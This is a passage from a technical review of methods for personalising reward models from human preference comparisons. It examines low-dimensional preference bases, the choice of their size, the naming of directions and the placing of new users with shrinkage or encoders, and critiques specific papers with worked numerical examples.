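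Echenique and colleagues convert each response time into an estimate of preference strength, give it a positive or negative sign based on the choice, and average the results. They estimate the unknown boundary from the same response times. If rewards are linear in known features, a regression on these signed estimates recovers the population's average weights, even when each person makes only one comparison. It does not recover individual weights, so in the shared-basis model it identifies the population direction but not each person's deviation from it.

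A test of the method used 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. The target was the average of preferences fitted separately to each person. With 5,000 anonymous choices, the estimate that included response times had a cosine similarity of about 0.998 with this target, while estimates from choices alone levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994. The improvement was consistent but small, reducing the angle between the estimate and the target from about 6.5 degrees to 3.6. The task also had only two features.

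The method assumes that everyone has the same boundary. If some people are more cautious, their slow answers will look like weak preferences. The time someone takes to compare two long responses also includes reading time, which depends on the text and the reader. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for both problems, but standard alignment datasets don't yet record response times, so nobody can test the method on them.

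## How many directions are needed, and what do they stand for?

Researchers have arrived at 8, 12, 21 and 100 as the number of directions needed to describe human preferences. These numbers are hard to compare because they can count different things: the main directions along which responses vary, the kinds of reason that explain most choices, or the directions along which people differ from one another. Researchers describe all three as low-dimensional, but the case for personal weights depends on how people differ, because responses and reasons can be low-dimensional even if everybody has the same tastes.

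Suppose responses differ independently in brevity and warmth, with a mean squared difference of 9 in brevity and 1 in warmth. Everyone gives brevity a weight of 1. Half of the population gives warmth a weight of 1, and the other half gives it a weight of −1.

| Direction | Share of the variation among responses | Comparisons in which it affects the reward more | Share of the disagreement between people |
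|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity | 90% | 80% | 0% |
| Warmth | 10% | 20% | 100% |

(The middle column assumes normally distributed differences.) If a researcher could keep only one direction and picked it by looking at the responses or at the reasons for choices, they would keep brevity. That basis could not represent any of the disagreement in this population.

More generally, let $C = \mathbb{E}[\Delta\Delta^\top]$ describe how the embeddings of two responses differ, and let $S$ be the covariance matrix of people's reward directions $Vw_u$. For a random pair of responses, the variance across people of the reward difference averages

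$$\operatorname{tr}(S\,C)$$

so a direction adds to disagreement only if responses differ along it and people weight it differently. Estimating $S$ requires knowing who made each choice.

### Variation among responses

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of vectors varies most, in decreasing order of variation. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, applied it to the differences Δ between chosen and rejected embeddings in about 550,000 comparisons, some labelled by people and others by a GPT model. They use each principal component as a separate reward function and call the set Decomposed Reward Models. PCA gives as many directions as the embedding has entries, 2,048 or 4,096, and the experiments use the first 100.

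These directions describe how the two responses in a pair tend to differ, and they depend little on which one was chosen. The components are the eigenvectors of $\Sigma = \mathbb{E}[\Delta\Delta^\top]$. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses turns Δ into −Δ, which leaves $\Delta\Delta^\top$ unchanged. Deciding every comparison by coin flip would therefore give the same components, except for the effect of subtracting the average difference beforehand.

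Luo and colleagues offer a derivation to connect the components with preferences. They assume that Δ averages zero and look for the direction θ that maximises the Bradley–Terry log-likelihood minus a penalty $\lambda\|\theta\|^2$. For small margins, they replace $1-\sigma(z)$ with the straight line $\tfrac12 + cz$ and obtain

$$\Sigma\theta = \frac{2\lambda}{c}\,\theta$$

which is the equation for an eigenvector of Σ. They call the connection approximate, but it fails under their own assumptions. The constant $c$ is −1/4, and a covariance matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so the only solution is θ = 0. This is what one would expect: if chosen and rejected responses don't differ on average, the best-fitting linear reward is zero.

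The experiments give the components better support. Luo and colleagues tested them on benchmark comparisons that each depend on one attribute, such as humour or scientific rigour. With embeddings from a small reward model, one component ranked 96% of the humour comparisons correctly, while an ordinary reward model ranked 69% correctly. Picking the best of 100 components after seeing their scores inflates the result, but not enough to explain the 96%. If 100 components ranked 80 comparisons at random, the best would score about 64%.

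The researchers then weighted the 100 components using five comparisons per attribute and compared them with 100 random directions, weighted in the same way.

| Source of the embeddings | Ordinary reward model | Best set of random directions | Principal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, 2 billion parameters | 71.4% | 84.8% | 90.0% |
| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | 84.4% | 87.5% | 93.1% |
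| Language model, 9 billion parameters | 74.6% | 63.0% | 79.6% |

With the smallest model, random directions achieve 72% of the gain, so most of the benefit there comes from having many directions to reweight, regardless of which directions they are. With the language model, random directions do worse than the ordinary reward model, so the components clearly matter there. In all three cases, however, the "users" were benchmark categories with one consistent criterion each, so the results don't show how many directions are needed to distinguish real people's preferences.

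*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) builds a basis of named directions without using any human choices. A language model reads pairs of options and writes reasons for choosing each one. It condenses the reasons into K dimensions, such as conciseness, and judges which option in further pairs scores higher on each dimension. For each dimension, a Bradley–Terry model turns these judgments into a score for every option, and a regression finds the direction in a 4,096-dimensional embedding space that best predicts the scores.

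Coverage is the share of the variation among options that lies in the method's K directions. PCA gives the highest possible coverage for any K, so Wojtowicz and colleagues also report coverage as a share of that maximum, shown in the last column.

| Domain | K | Coverage | Share of the PCA maximum | Coverage of PCA with the same K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 10 | 15.1% | 57.8% | 26% |
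| Films | 10 | 14.6% | 46.8% | 31% |
| Wines | 15 | 17.2% | 53.0% | 32% |
| Language-model responses | 15 | 6.2% | 14.4% | 43% |

PCA compresses language-model responses better than it compresses the other options, but the named dimensions cover these responses worst. This is probably because coverage is measured on pairs of options drawn at random from the whole collection, so two responses will often answer different prompts and differ mainly in subject. A recipe and a bug fix, for example, have very different embeddings, but people don't have to choose between responses to different prompts.

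The ten named directions cover only about half as much variation as the first ten principal components, but this did little harm to prediction. In two experiments, about 900 participants each made 20 choices between actions in moral dilemmas or between films. Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted each participant's weights on the named directions, on the principal components and on ten random directions. Among participants who saw only the choices, the named directions predicted held-out choices better than the random ones by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. Across all participants, the named directions did better than the principal components on dilemmas and about equally well on films.

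So the amount of variation a direction captures is a poor guide to whether people care about it. These experiments do not show whether people differ along the ten directions. Each model used one participant's choices, so tastes that all participants share could produce the same advantage over random directions. Wojtowicz and colleagues did not test the basis for language-model responses on people.

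### Variation in the reasons for choices

In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) counted the likely reasons for users' preferences. They used 18,319 single-turn English comparisons without ties from Chatbot Arena, a public collection of conversations in which users compare two language models' responses. For each comparison, GPT-4o read both responses and the user's choice, then listed the most likely "stylistic" reasons for it. This produced 4,469 different labels, which GPT-4o grouped into 230 categories. The researchers kept the 21 that appeared in at least 1% of the comparisons.

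Vodrahalli and colleagues conclude that these 21 categories capture more than 89% of "preference variation across individuals", but their analysis can't support this description because it never uses the identity of the person who chose. Elsewhere, they describe the same figure as a share of the 4,469 labels and as a share of the dataset. The first description doesn't match their own counts, in which the 21 categories contain 2,752 labels, or 62%. The figure is most plausibly a share of the data, where common labels count more than rare ones.

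Coverage of this kind can be high even when people agree. GPT-4o listed clarity as a reason for 48% of the choices, thoroughness for 39% and accuracy for 29%. Vodrahalli and colleagues attribute this partly to the mixture of strong and weak language models in Chatbot Arena. If one response is clear and the other muddled, nearly everyone will choose the clear one, and the choice will add to the count for clarity without showing how people differ.

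The number 21 also depends on the 1% cutoff. A 2% cutoff would leave 13 categories, and a 5% cutoff would leave seven. The categories don't match directions one to one. The researchers told GPT-4o to phrase every preference as wanting more of something, so a wish for short answers counts as "concise" and a wish for long ones as "thoroughness". A linear basis might need only one direction for both.

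To check GPT-4o's reasons, Vodrahalli and colleagues showed 50 paid raters 20 comparisons each, told them that most people preferred one of the responses (in fact, one user had chosen it), and asked them to select the likely reasons. Raters selected GPT-4o's reason more than 70% of the time and "other reason(s)" only 8% of the time. This is good evidence that the reasons sound plausible to other people. The researchers also infer that the categories cover over 90% of human preferences, but the low rate for "other" doesn't establish this, because the raters were explaining somebody else's choice from a list.

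### Choosing K

When researchers fit a basis to choices by identified people, they usually keep the number of directions, K, that gives the best predictions on a validation set. Lee and colleagues tried 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 directions for their method, VRF. Accuracy peaked at 8 on PersonalLLM and Reddit TL;DR and at 12 on PRISM, and fell slightly with more directions.

The K that predicts best can differ from the number of directions that generated the preferences. PersonalLLM combines ten reward models, and in its most diverse version nearly every simulated user follows just one of them. Eight directions still did better than twelve. Some of the ten reward models probably rank responses so similarly that separating them isn't worth the added estimation error.

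Eldagla and colleagues simulated personas with tastes in ten concepts, and the same pattern was stronger there. RBD reached 89% accuracy with one direction, and its accuracy stopped improving at K = 4. Accuracy depends only on which response gets the higher reward, so a crude approximation of someone's reward can predict most of their choices.

With data from real people, validation may not identify a best K. In Community Alignment, RBD was about three percentage points more accurate than the original reward model at every K from 1 to 20. LoRe nearly matched the original model at K = 1 but was about three points less accurate at K = 5 or more, because it memorised the training comparisons. K = 1 was therefore best for LoRe, although no K was clearly best for RBD on the same data. A best K of 1 can mean that the method needs a stronger penalty.

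Small differences in accuracy between values of K may also be noise. An accuracy of 60% on 5,000 held-out comparisons has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. Testing every K on the same comparisons reduces the uncertainty about these differences, but fitting each K from several random starts is still necessary. Another check is to shuffle the names attached to the comparisons and refit. If the shuffled data support as many personal directions as the real data, those directions are fitting noise.

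| Work | Number | What determined it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | About 100 | Accuracy stopped improving | Directions in which paired responses differ |
| Vodrahalli and colleagues | 21 | A 1% cutoff | Categories of reasons |
| Wojtowicz and colleagues | 10 or 15 | The researchers' choice | Named qualities of options |
| Lee and colleagues | 8 or 12 | Accuracy for identified people | Shared scores |
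| Eldagla and colleagues | 8 | The researchers' choice, with similar accuracy from 1 to 20 | Shared directions |

Even in the last two rows, the fitted basis also has to represent what people have in common, so these rows don't directly measure the variation among people. Measuring that variation requires counting the directions that the personal deviations need after the model has accounted for the population direction. If those deviations don't improve prediction, as Eldagla and colleagues found on real data, the count could be zero for practical purposes.

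### How a small K can erase a minority

Suppose 95 people care only about brevity, with weights (1, 0), and five care only about warmth, with weights (0, 1). The squared singular values of the table of weights are 95 and 5, so the best approximation with one direction keeps brevity and 95% of the table's total squared size. But it gives the five people who care about warmth weights of (0, 0). Any two responses then have the same reward for them, and the model predicts each of their choices with probability 0.5.

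Average accuracy barely registers the loss. If each person's true reward predicts 88% of their choices, two directions give an accuracy of 88% and one direction gives

$$0.95 \times 88\% + 0.05 \times 50\% = 86.1\%$$

Average accuracy falls by only 1.9 percentage points, but accuracy for the five people falls by 38 points. The simplex constraint would change the form of the error. With K = 1, it would give the five people the majority's reward. The model would then make confident predictions about their choices, but these would be no more accurate than chance if warmth and brevity are unrelated.

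The five people risk being left out because they care about a different quality, not because they disagree with the majority. If they instead opposed the majority, with weights of (−1, 0), one direction with signed weights would represent all 100 people exactly. Warmth would become the first direction only if the five had weights more than 4.4 times as large as everyone else's. The same problem occurs at larger K when there are more groups. If groups of 60, 20, 10, 5 and 5 people each care about a different, unrelated quality, three directions keep 90% of the total and leave out the two smallest groups.

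Subtracting the 100 people's average weights, (0.95, 0.05), separates the population direction from individual differences. Everyone's deviation from this average lies along a single line, brevity minus warmth, and the five people account for 95% of the squared deviations. A model with a population direction and one personal direction therefore represents everybody. Most of the 95% attributed to brevity in the first calculation reflected shared taste rather than variation among people.

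This fix fails if the majority varies more. Suppose half of the 95 have a weight of 0.5 on brevity and the other half have 1.5, and the five people are unchanged. The best single personal direction then mostly measures how much people care about brevity. It captures 88% of the squared deviations, but it gives the five people a weight of 0.26 on warmth instead of their true weight of 1.

A designer could look for such people by checking accuracy for each person before choosing K. But Lee and colleagues have only about nine held-out comparisons per person in PRISM. At 60% accuracy, the standard error for one person is about 16 percentage points, so it is hard to tell whether the model serves someone badly or their low accuracy is due to chance. Finding a small group requires either more choices from each person or some other information about who might belong to it.

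### Which directions can have names

A fitted basis can be rotated without changing any prediction, so its columns do not necessarily correspond to human values, and a label on a raw column may reflect only the random initialization. Eldagla and colleagues point out that, in RBD, a suitable rotation can give a column any cosine with a concept such as helpfulness.

A researcher can instead interpret the population direction or a person's reward direction, since rotation changes neither. Where separate axes are necessary, Eldagla and colleagues propose applying singular value decomposition to people's deviations from the population direction, then varimax, a standard rotation designed to make each axis depend strongly on a few entries and weakly on the rest. The resulting axes depend on how people differ, not on the arbitrary columns of V. They still depend on the choice of rotation rule, since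 another rule would give different axes in the same subspace.

The perpendicular axes of PCA need not match separate qualities that people care about. In tests by Luo and colleagues, the component that scored best on humour, with 96% accuracy, also tied for best on user-friendliness, so "humour" would be a misleading name for it. Another component scored best on both storytelling and linguistic creativity. The researchers did not examine what each component measures.

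Lee and colleagues label each of their K directions by finding the five users closest to it, sampling ten of their comparisons, and asking a language model what drives the choices. For eight directions on PRISM, this gave names such as "conversational & natural" and "empathetic & principled", although twelve directions predicted best. The procedure describes the users near a direction rather than how the direction scores responses. If nearly all users like natural-sounding answers, ten comparisons from any five of them may suggest the label "conversational & natural". A stricter test would have a judge use the label to guess which of two new responses the direction scores higher.

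### How well the names hold up

A common way to test a name for a direction is to build a concept vector. A language model writes pairs of responses that differ in one concept, for example with and without confidence, and the average difference between their embeddings is the concept's vector. Eldagla and colleagues compared the population direction in Community Alignment with eleven such vectors. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, 95% of random directions have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero with any given direction. Seven of the eleven concepts exceeded this chance level, and confidence had the largest cosine, 0.077. A cosine of that size is hard to attribute to chance, but the confidence vector accounts for only 0.6% of the population direction's squared length.

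The concept vectors also depend on which language model writes the examples. When two language models received identical prompts for six concepts, their vectors agreed as follows:

| Concept | Cosine between the two versions |
|---|---|
| Creativity | 0.95 |
| Formatting | 0.93 |
| Diversity | 0.83 |
| Fluency | 0.78 |
| Confidence | 0.76 |
| Repetition | −0.25 |
| Mean | 0.67 |

Vectors from two halves of the same model's examples had cosines between 0.85 and 0.99, so random variation in the examples doesn't explain the differences between models. The two models' vectors for repetition point in opposite directions, although Eldagla and colleagues inspected both sets of examples and found them correct. Each model may have changed something else along with the repetition, such as length or tone. Researchers could therefore conclude that people like repetition or that they dislike it, depending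 on which model wrote the examples. Eldagla and colleagues recommend either reporting which model was used or averaging over several.

Names that sound different can also refer to nearly the same direction. Eldagla and colleagues measure this with the effective rank, the exponential of the entropy of the singular values $s_i$ of the set of concept vectors:

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{s_i}{\sum_j s_j}$$

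The library's eleven vectors have an effective rank of 3.5, where 1 would mean they were identical and 11 would mean they were perpendicular and of equal length. Its vectors for safety and values have a cosine of 0.98, so a direction that matches one will match the other. The dimensions that Wojtowicz and colleagues found for language-model responses also overlap. They include both "actionability" and "practicality", and both "conciseness" and "efficiency". On average, the other fourteen dimensions predict 46% of the variation in each one, compared with 10% for wines.

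Any comparison of directions in embedding space by cosine has another weakness. The cosine weights every dimension equally, but responses vary much more along some dimensions than others. For example, suppose two directions are (1, 2) and (1, −2), and the two entries of the response embeddings are uncorrelated, with variances of 100 and 1. The cosine between the directions is −0.6, but the scores they give to responses have a correlation of 0.92, because the directions differ only in the second entry, which hardly varies across responses.

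In real data, two directions can have a low cosine and still score responses similarly. Eldagla and colleagues fitted population directions to two separate halves of the Community Alignment users. The directions had a cosine of only 0.37, but their scores had a correlation of 0.92, and they were about equally accurate on the same comparisons. The population direction also has a cosine of 0.05 with the last layer of the original reward model, while their scores have a correlation of 0.75. A low cosine with "helpfulness" is therefore weak evidence that a direction has nothing to do with helpfulness. Comparing the scores that two directions give to real pairs of responses is more informative.

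A test on real choices pooled across people can miss opposing preferences, just as anonymous comparisons can. In Community Alignment, a rule based on word count alone predicted 50.8% of 66,540 held-out choices. This rules out a strong preference for length that everyone shares, but half the population could still prefer longer responses and the other half shorter ones.

Personal directions are harder to identify than the population direction. Even among simulated personas, whose true directions were known, RBD matched only about half of users to their own direction rather than another user's. Eldagla and colleagues did not try to name personal directions in the real datasets.

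Another way to test whether a category's name fits is to train a model on the comparisons in that category. Vodrahalli and colleagues did this for each of their categories with two small language models and had another language model judge the results. Training on the "concise" category shortened one model's responses by about 60%, so that name clearly describes something the comparisons have in common. Across both models, however, the quality named by the category improved significantly in only about 40% of cases, and training on "clarity" made one model's responses less clear.

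People can also judge the names for themselves. In experiments by Wojtowicz and colleagues, some participants saw three inferences after each choice, such as "You prioritize moral integrity", and could remove or adjust them. For both dilemmas and films, participants preferred the summaries of their preferences that used their corrections. Letting them keep or remove inferences improved prediction accuracy by 4.5 percentage points for dilemmas but had no reliable effect for films (−0.7 points). Letting them adjust the strength of each inference improved accuracy by 2.3 points for dilemmas and 2.6 for films. The film participants who could only keep or remove inferences still clearly preferred the corrected summaries, even though their corrections did not reliably improve the predictions.

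## How is a new person placed on the basis from a few choices?

Once the basis is fitted, a newcomer adds only K unknowns. The system keeps the basis rewards fixed and looks for the weights that best explain the newcomer's own comparisons. Let $d_i$ be the K score differences between the chosen and the rejected response in comparison $i$. The estimate minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\big(1+e^{-\,w\cdot d_i}\big)+\frac{\beta}{2}\|w\|^2$$

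which is ordinary logistic regression with K inputs. Shenfeld and colleagues use this form, with signed weights. Bose and colleagues drop the penalty ($\beta = 0$) and keep the simplex constraint.

Because the scores are fixed, finding a new person's weights is the easy, convex half of the earlier fitting problem. PAL-A remains harder to fit because its weights pass through a neural network.

A newcomer's weights are easy to calculate, but the estimate can be bad. If some signed weights reproduce all of the newcomer's choices, doubling them always lowers the logistic loss, so the estimate grows without limit unless a penalty is added. Such perfect fits are common. With K = 5 and ten comparisons, signed weights can reproduce half of all possible sets of answers, so someone who answered by flipping a coin would have an even chance of being fitted perfectly.

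The simplex constraint keeps the weights finite, but the fitted weights can still be extreme. After a single choice, the best fit puts all the weight on the direction with the largest score difference. In the flight example, someone who chooses the curt response A over the sympathetic response B gets weights of (1, 0), as if they cared only about brevity. Yet a person with weights (0.5, 0.5) would make the same choice 62% of the time.

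### How much each comparison reveals

For a single direction, a comparison with score difference $d$ contributes $p(1-p)\,d^2$ of statistical information about the weight, where $p$ is the probability of the person's choice. The standard error of the weight is one divided by the square root of the total. If the weight is near zero, $p(1-p)$ is 1/4, so five comparisons with a difference of 1 give

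$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{5 \times 1/4}} = 0.89$$

A 95% interval then extends about 1.75 on either side of the estimate, which is too wide to distinguish a person with a weight of +1 on brevity from one with −1. If the responses differ by 2 instead of 1, the standard error falls to 0.45. Reaching 0.45 with differences of 1 would take twenty comparisons, so the choice of comparisons matters as much as the number.

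| Score difference in each of five comparisons | Standard error if the weight is 0 | Standard error if the weight is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 1.01 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 1.10 |

The last column shows that a larger difference isn't always better. A person with a weight of 1 who sees a difference of 5 chooses the briefer response 99% of the time. Their answers confirm that they like brevity but reveal little about how much. (The formula is a large-sample approximation, so with five comparisons all these figures are rough.)

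### Choosing which questions to ask

PReF, the method of Shenfeld and colleagues, selects each question according to what the previous answers have left uncertain. It keeps a matrix of the information so far,

$$H = \beta I + \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\, d_i d_i^\top$$

and measures its uncertainty about a new pair of responses, with score differences $d$, as $\sqrt{d^\top H^{-1} d}$. It asks about the pair with the highest value, refits the weights and repeats.

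Suppose $\beta = 1$, the estimated weights are near zero, and in each of four comparisons one response was both briefer and warmer than the other by 2 points. The answers give information about the sum of the two weights but can't separate them. Another comparison of the same kind has an uncertainty of 0.94, while a comparison between a response 2 points briefer and one 2 points warmer has an uncertainty of 2.83, so PReF chooses the second. Shenfeld and colleagues also describe how to steer a language model to write such a pair, with scores at opposite ends of the least certain direction.

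The rule discounts past comparisons whose answers were predictable, but it doesn't account for how predictable the next answer is. It can therefore select a pair with a very large difference even if the current weights already make the answer almost certain. Multiplying the squared uncertainty by the new pair's $p(1-p)$ would correct this.

In simulations, PReF needed 15 selected comparisons to match the accuracy it reached with more than 40 random ones. Shenfeld and colleagues say that about ten answers are enough to infer a person's reward. The main evidence comes from 84 simulated users, each a copy of GPT-4o instructed to prefer two traits, such as concise and humorous, from seven pairs of opposites. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which a language-model judge chose the personalised response over the original model's.

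| Answers from the new user | PReF | VPL | PAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 78% | 56% |
| 10 | 83% | 80% | 59% |
| 20 | 85% | 80% | 61% |

PReF gains little after ten answers, but these users are unusually easy to place because each has two strong tastes and no others. Seven well-chosen, noise-free yes-or-no answers would be enough to tell all 84 apart. Real people also differ in how much they care, and the standard errors above suggest that ten answers can establish the sign of a few strong preferences but not the size of many weak ones. Shenfeld and colleagues used 15 selected answers from each person when they tested PReF on human volunteers.

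*Comparison-based Active Preference Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization* (2024) describes another method that learns a profile from selected comparisons. It shows that the estimates converge but not how fast, so its theory can't be used to work out how many questions are enough.

### Borrowing from the population

PReF's penalty pulls a newcomer's weights towards zero. Someone who has made no choices gets weights of zero, so every response has the same reward for them. A more useful default is the population's average weights, $\bar w$. Replacing $\|w\|^2$ with $\|w-\bar w\|^2$ in the penalty means that a newcomer starts with the population's reward and moves away from it as their choices accumulate. Statisticians call this shrinkage. RBD does this by penalising each person's deviation from shared weights.

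Suppose weights on brevity average 0.5 in the population, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A newcomer compares five pairs of responses whose brevity scores differ by 1, and picks the briefer response twice. Their choices alone give an estimated weight of −0.41. With a penalty matched to the population's spread ($\beta = 1/0.5^2 = 4$), the estimate is +0.29. If they instead pick the briefer response in twenty of fifty such comparisons, the estimate with the same penalty is −0.18.

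The next table shows the approximate mean squared error of the weight for newcomers from this population.

| Comparisons | Population average | Own choices only | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.19 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

With fewer than 16 comparisons, ignoring a newcomer's choices is better than relying on them alone. Shrinkage works better than either, and it helps most when people are similar and have made few comparisons. With 100 comparisons, it makes almost no difference.

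These are averages, and the estimates are less accurate for unusual people. A newcomer whose true weight is −1 typically gets an estimate of about +0.16 after five comparisons, which has the wrong sign. Shrinkage towards a single average also works poorly for a population divided into camps, because nobody may be close to the average.

A comparison by Lee and colleagues suggests that accuracy can fall sharply when new people are placed on the basis. On the most diverse simulated population in PersonalLLM, PReF predicted 94.4% of the held-out choices of seen users but only 81.1% for unseen users, well below the pooled model's 90.5%. LoRe, whose simplex constraint limits how far off an estimate can be, fell only from 89.4% to 88.6%. PReF's basis worked well for the users whose choices were used to fit it, so much of the loss probably comes from estimating new users' weights. The test also used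 comparisons already in the dataset, so PReF could not select its own questions.

Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, learn the shared starting weights $w_0$ instead of taking an average. They split each seen user's comparisons into two parts. Their method takes a few gradient steps from $w_0$ on one part, then adjusts both $w_0$ and the basis to reduce the adapted weights' loss on the other. To place a new person, it takes the same few steps from $w_0$ on that person's comparisons.

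Stopping after a few steps also shrinks a person's weights toward $w_0$. With a step size of 0.1 and five steps, five comparisons (at a difference of 1) move the weights about halfway from $w_0$ to those that best fit the person's own choices. Twenty comparisons move them 97% of the way, because more comparisons make the loss steeper.

Cai and colleagues try to protect people with unusual tastes by giving more weight in training to users whose loss remains high after adaptation. This can help when those tastes are consistent, but a high loss can also mean that a person chose carelessly, and then the extra weight amplifies noise. Cai and colleagues report better few-shot accuracy than competing methods, including for users who are hard to fit.

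Another option is to look for seen users who resemble the newcomer. Choi, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *CoPL*, represent each seen user as a vector, learned from a graph that links users to the responses they chose or rejected. For a newcomer, the method finds seen users connected through responses that both sides liked, and averages their vectors. User $u$'s share of the average is

$$a_u \propto \Big(\prod_i P_u(\text{choice } i)\Big)^{1/\kappa}$$

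where $P_u(\text{choice } i)$ is the probability that $u$ would have made the newcomer's $i$-th choice, and $\kappa$ controls how strongly the best matches dominate. When $\kappa = 1$, this is Bayes' rule, with each of these seen users treated as an equally likely guess at who the newcomer is.

The same rule would work on a shared preference basis. Suppose that one seen user cares only about brevity, the other cares only about warmth, and a newcomer chooses A in the flight example. The seen users would choose A with probabilities 0.88 and 0.27, so their shares, and therefore the newcomer's weights, are 0.77 and 0.23. After a second choice with the same score differences, the weight on brevity rises to 0.91. These weights change much less abruptly than those of the simplex fit, which jumped to (1, 0) after one choice. The rule also works when users fall into camps, because it does not pull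 the newcomer towards an average of everybody.

This method cannot place a newcomer beyond the most extreme user it has already seen, and the newcomer must judge responses that are already in the graph. Choi and colleagues report that it is more accurate for unseen users than other personalised models, but their test favours the method because every newcomer closely resembles thousands of other users. The test has 10,000 simulated users in only two or four groups, with an average of 8 or 16 comparisons per user.

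### Encoders and posterior collapse

An encoder replaces fitting with a single pass through a network trained on other people's comparisons. In VPL, which Poddar, Wan and colleagues introduced in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024), the encoder turns a person's comparisons $D_u$ into a Gaussian distribution $q$ over a vector $z$. A second network, the decoder, computes rewards from the response and a sample of $z$. Training maximises

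$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}\big[\log P(\text{choices}\mid z)\big]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid D_u)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big)$$

The second term measures how far the person's distribution is from a standard normal. It is a form of shrinkage, and it is zero if the encoder returns the standard normal for everybody. The decoder can then predict choices from the text alone, without using $z$, which makes VPL a pooled model. This failure, called posterior collapse, was already known from other models with similar encoders.

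In *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim and Kim (2026) found this collapse in VPL. Each of their simulated users judges responses by one criterion, such as honesty or helpfulness, from a set of two or four, using scores from GPT-4. To detect collapse, they measure the share of active units, which are the entries of $z$ whose mean varies noticeably between users. The table gives results for a language model with 3 billion parameters. SPL is Kim and Kim's own method.

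| Method | Accuracy, two types | Active units | Accuracy, four types | Active units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 62.3% | – | 57.1% | – |
| VPL | 62.4% | 88% | 57.0% | 0% |
| SPL | 63.3% | 93% | 61.6% | 82% |

With four types, VPL collapsed at all three values of $\beta$ that Kim and Kim tried. Reducing $\beta$ does not reliably prevent collapse, because with two types VPL collapsed at the smallest value but not at the middle one. The table also shows that avoiding collapse doesn't guarantee better predictions. With two types, 88% of VPL's units were active, so the encoder's output varied between people, yet VPL's accuracy was about the same as the pooled model's.

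Swap-guided preference learning (SPL) pairs each user with an imaginary opposite who made every choice the other way round. Kim and Kim noticed that, in a run where VPL worked, this swap reversed the sign of the encoder's mean and left the variance unchanged. SPL penalizes the encoder when either property fails to hold. A collapsed encoder gives the user and the opposite the same mean, so it incurs a high penalty.

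PReF has this mirror property because reversing every choice changes each $d_i$ to $-d_i$, which changes the weights that minimise the loss from $w$ to $-w$. The property doesn't hold under the simplex constraint or with shrinkage towards population weights, and it isn't obviously desirable. If most people prefer clear responses, few newcomers will always prefer muddled ones.

On its own, the mirror penalty raised VPL's accuracy with four types only from 57.0% to 57.6%. The larger gain came from transforming the Gaussian into a more flexible distribution, with separate inputs for the information that reverses under the swap and the information that doesn't. With an 8-billion-parameter model, this transformation alone gave 59.1%. Adding either the penalty or a decoder that makes stronger use of $z$ gave about 62.1%, and adding both gave 62.2%. SPL's lead over the pooled model on the smaller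 language model shrank to 1.2 points when users supplied only two to four comparisons.

### Speed and calibration

VRF, the method of Lee and colleagues, also uses an encoder, but its output determines weights on a shared basis. Computing a newcomer's weights takes 0.6 milliseconds with VRF and 0.2 with VPL, compared with 83 to 114 milliseconds for PAL, LoRe and PReF, which fit weights by gradient descent. These times exclude running the language model on the newcomer's comparisons. Processing a million users one after another would take ten minutes with VRF and roughly a day or more with the gradient-descent methods.

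Speed is a weak reason to prefer an encoder to a linear fit. A single person would not notice a delay of a tenth of a second, and the gap in speed partly reflects the choice of algorithm. With eight weights and ten comparisons, Newton's method would need only a few steps, each of which solves eight linear equations.

A better reason to use an encoder is accuracy when data are scarce. On PRISM, VRF's lead over PAL, its closest competitor, was largest, at 1.9 points, when newcomers supplied a single comparison. However, an encoder may not make good use of more data. In simulations by Shenfeld and colleagues, VPL matched PReF after five answers but did not improve between ten and twenty, while PReF did.

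Lee and colleagues also tested calibration, or whether choices predicted with 70% probability happen 70% of the time. Expected calibration error groups predictions by their probability and averages the gap between predicted and actual rates. VRF reduced this error from 0.084 to 0.027 on PRISM and from 0.016 to 0.010 on the most diverse PersonalLLM population. On Reddit TL;DR, VRF reduced it from 0.135 to 0.076 with 100 training comparisons per seen user. With 150, the error was slightly higher with VRF (0.122 against 0.116), but the difference was well within the noise.

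The comparison is only with the pooled model, so it doesn't show that representing uncertainty about people caused the improvement. VRF moves predictions towards 0.5 when the K directions disagree about a pair of responses, and almost any shift towards 0.5 helps an overconfident model. A fairer test would compare VRF with LoRe, or with a pooled model whose rewards are all divided by a constant chosen on validation data.

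### Correcting the estimate in words

All these methods have to infer why a person made a choice. If someone picks a film with more humour and more action than the alternative, the fit raises their weights on both. More choices could show which of the two mattered, but the person already knows this. Wojtowicz and colleagues, whose basis has named directions, let people correct what the model infers from each choice.

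The corrections form a profile $\bar\theta$, with one number for each direction. The final weights minimise

$$\text{logistic loss}+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2+\frac{\mu}{2}\|w-\bar\theta\|^2$$

This is again shrinkage towards a centre, but the centre comes from the person's own statements. In the simpler version of the interface, people can only keep or remove an inference. A removed inference counts as zero, so deleting "likes action" moves the profile towards indifference but can't record a dislike. In the other version, people rate each film quality on five levels, from "prefer to skip" to "love".

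Corrections improved accuracy in three of the four experimental conditions. The benefit was greatest after the first few choices and shrank over the rest of the twenty, as expected if the corrections mainly make up for missing data. The gains also depend on not giving the corrections too much weight. During the experiment $\mu$ was 2, but when Wojtowicz and colleagues later selected it by cross-validation, values between 0.01 and 1 nearly always predicted moral choices better.

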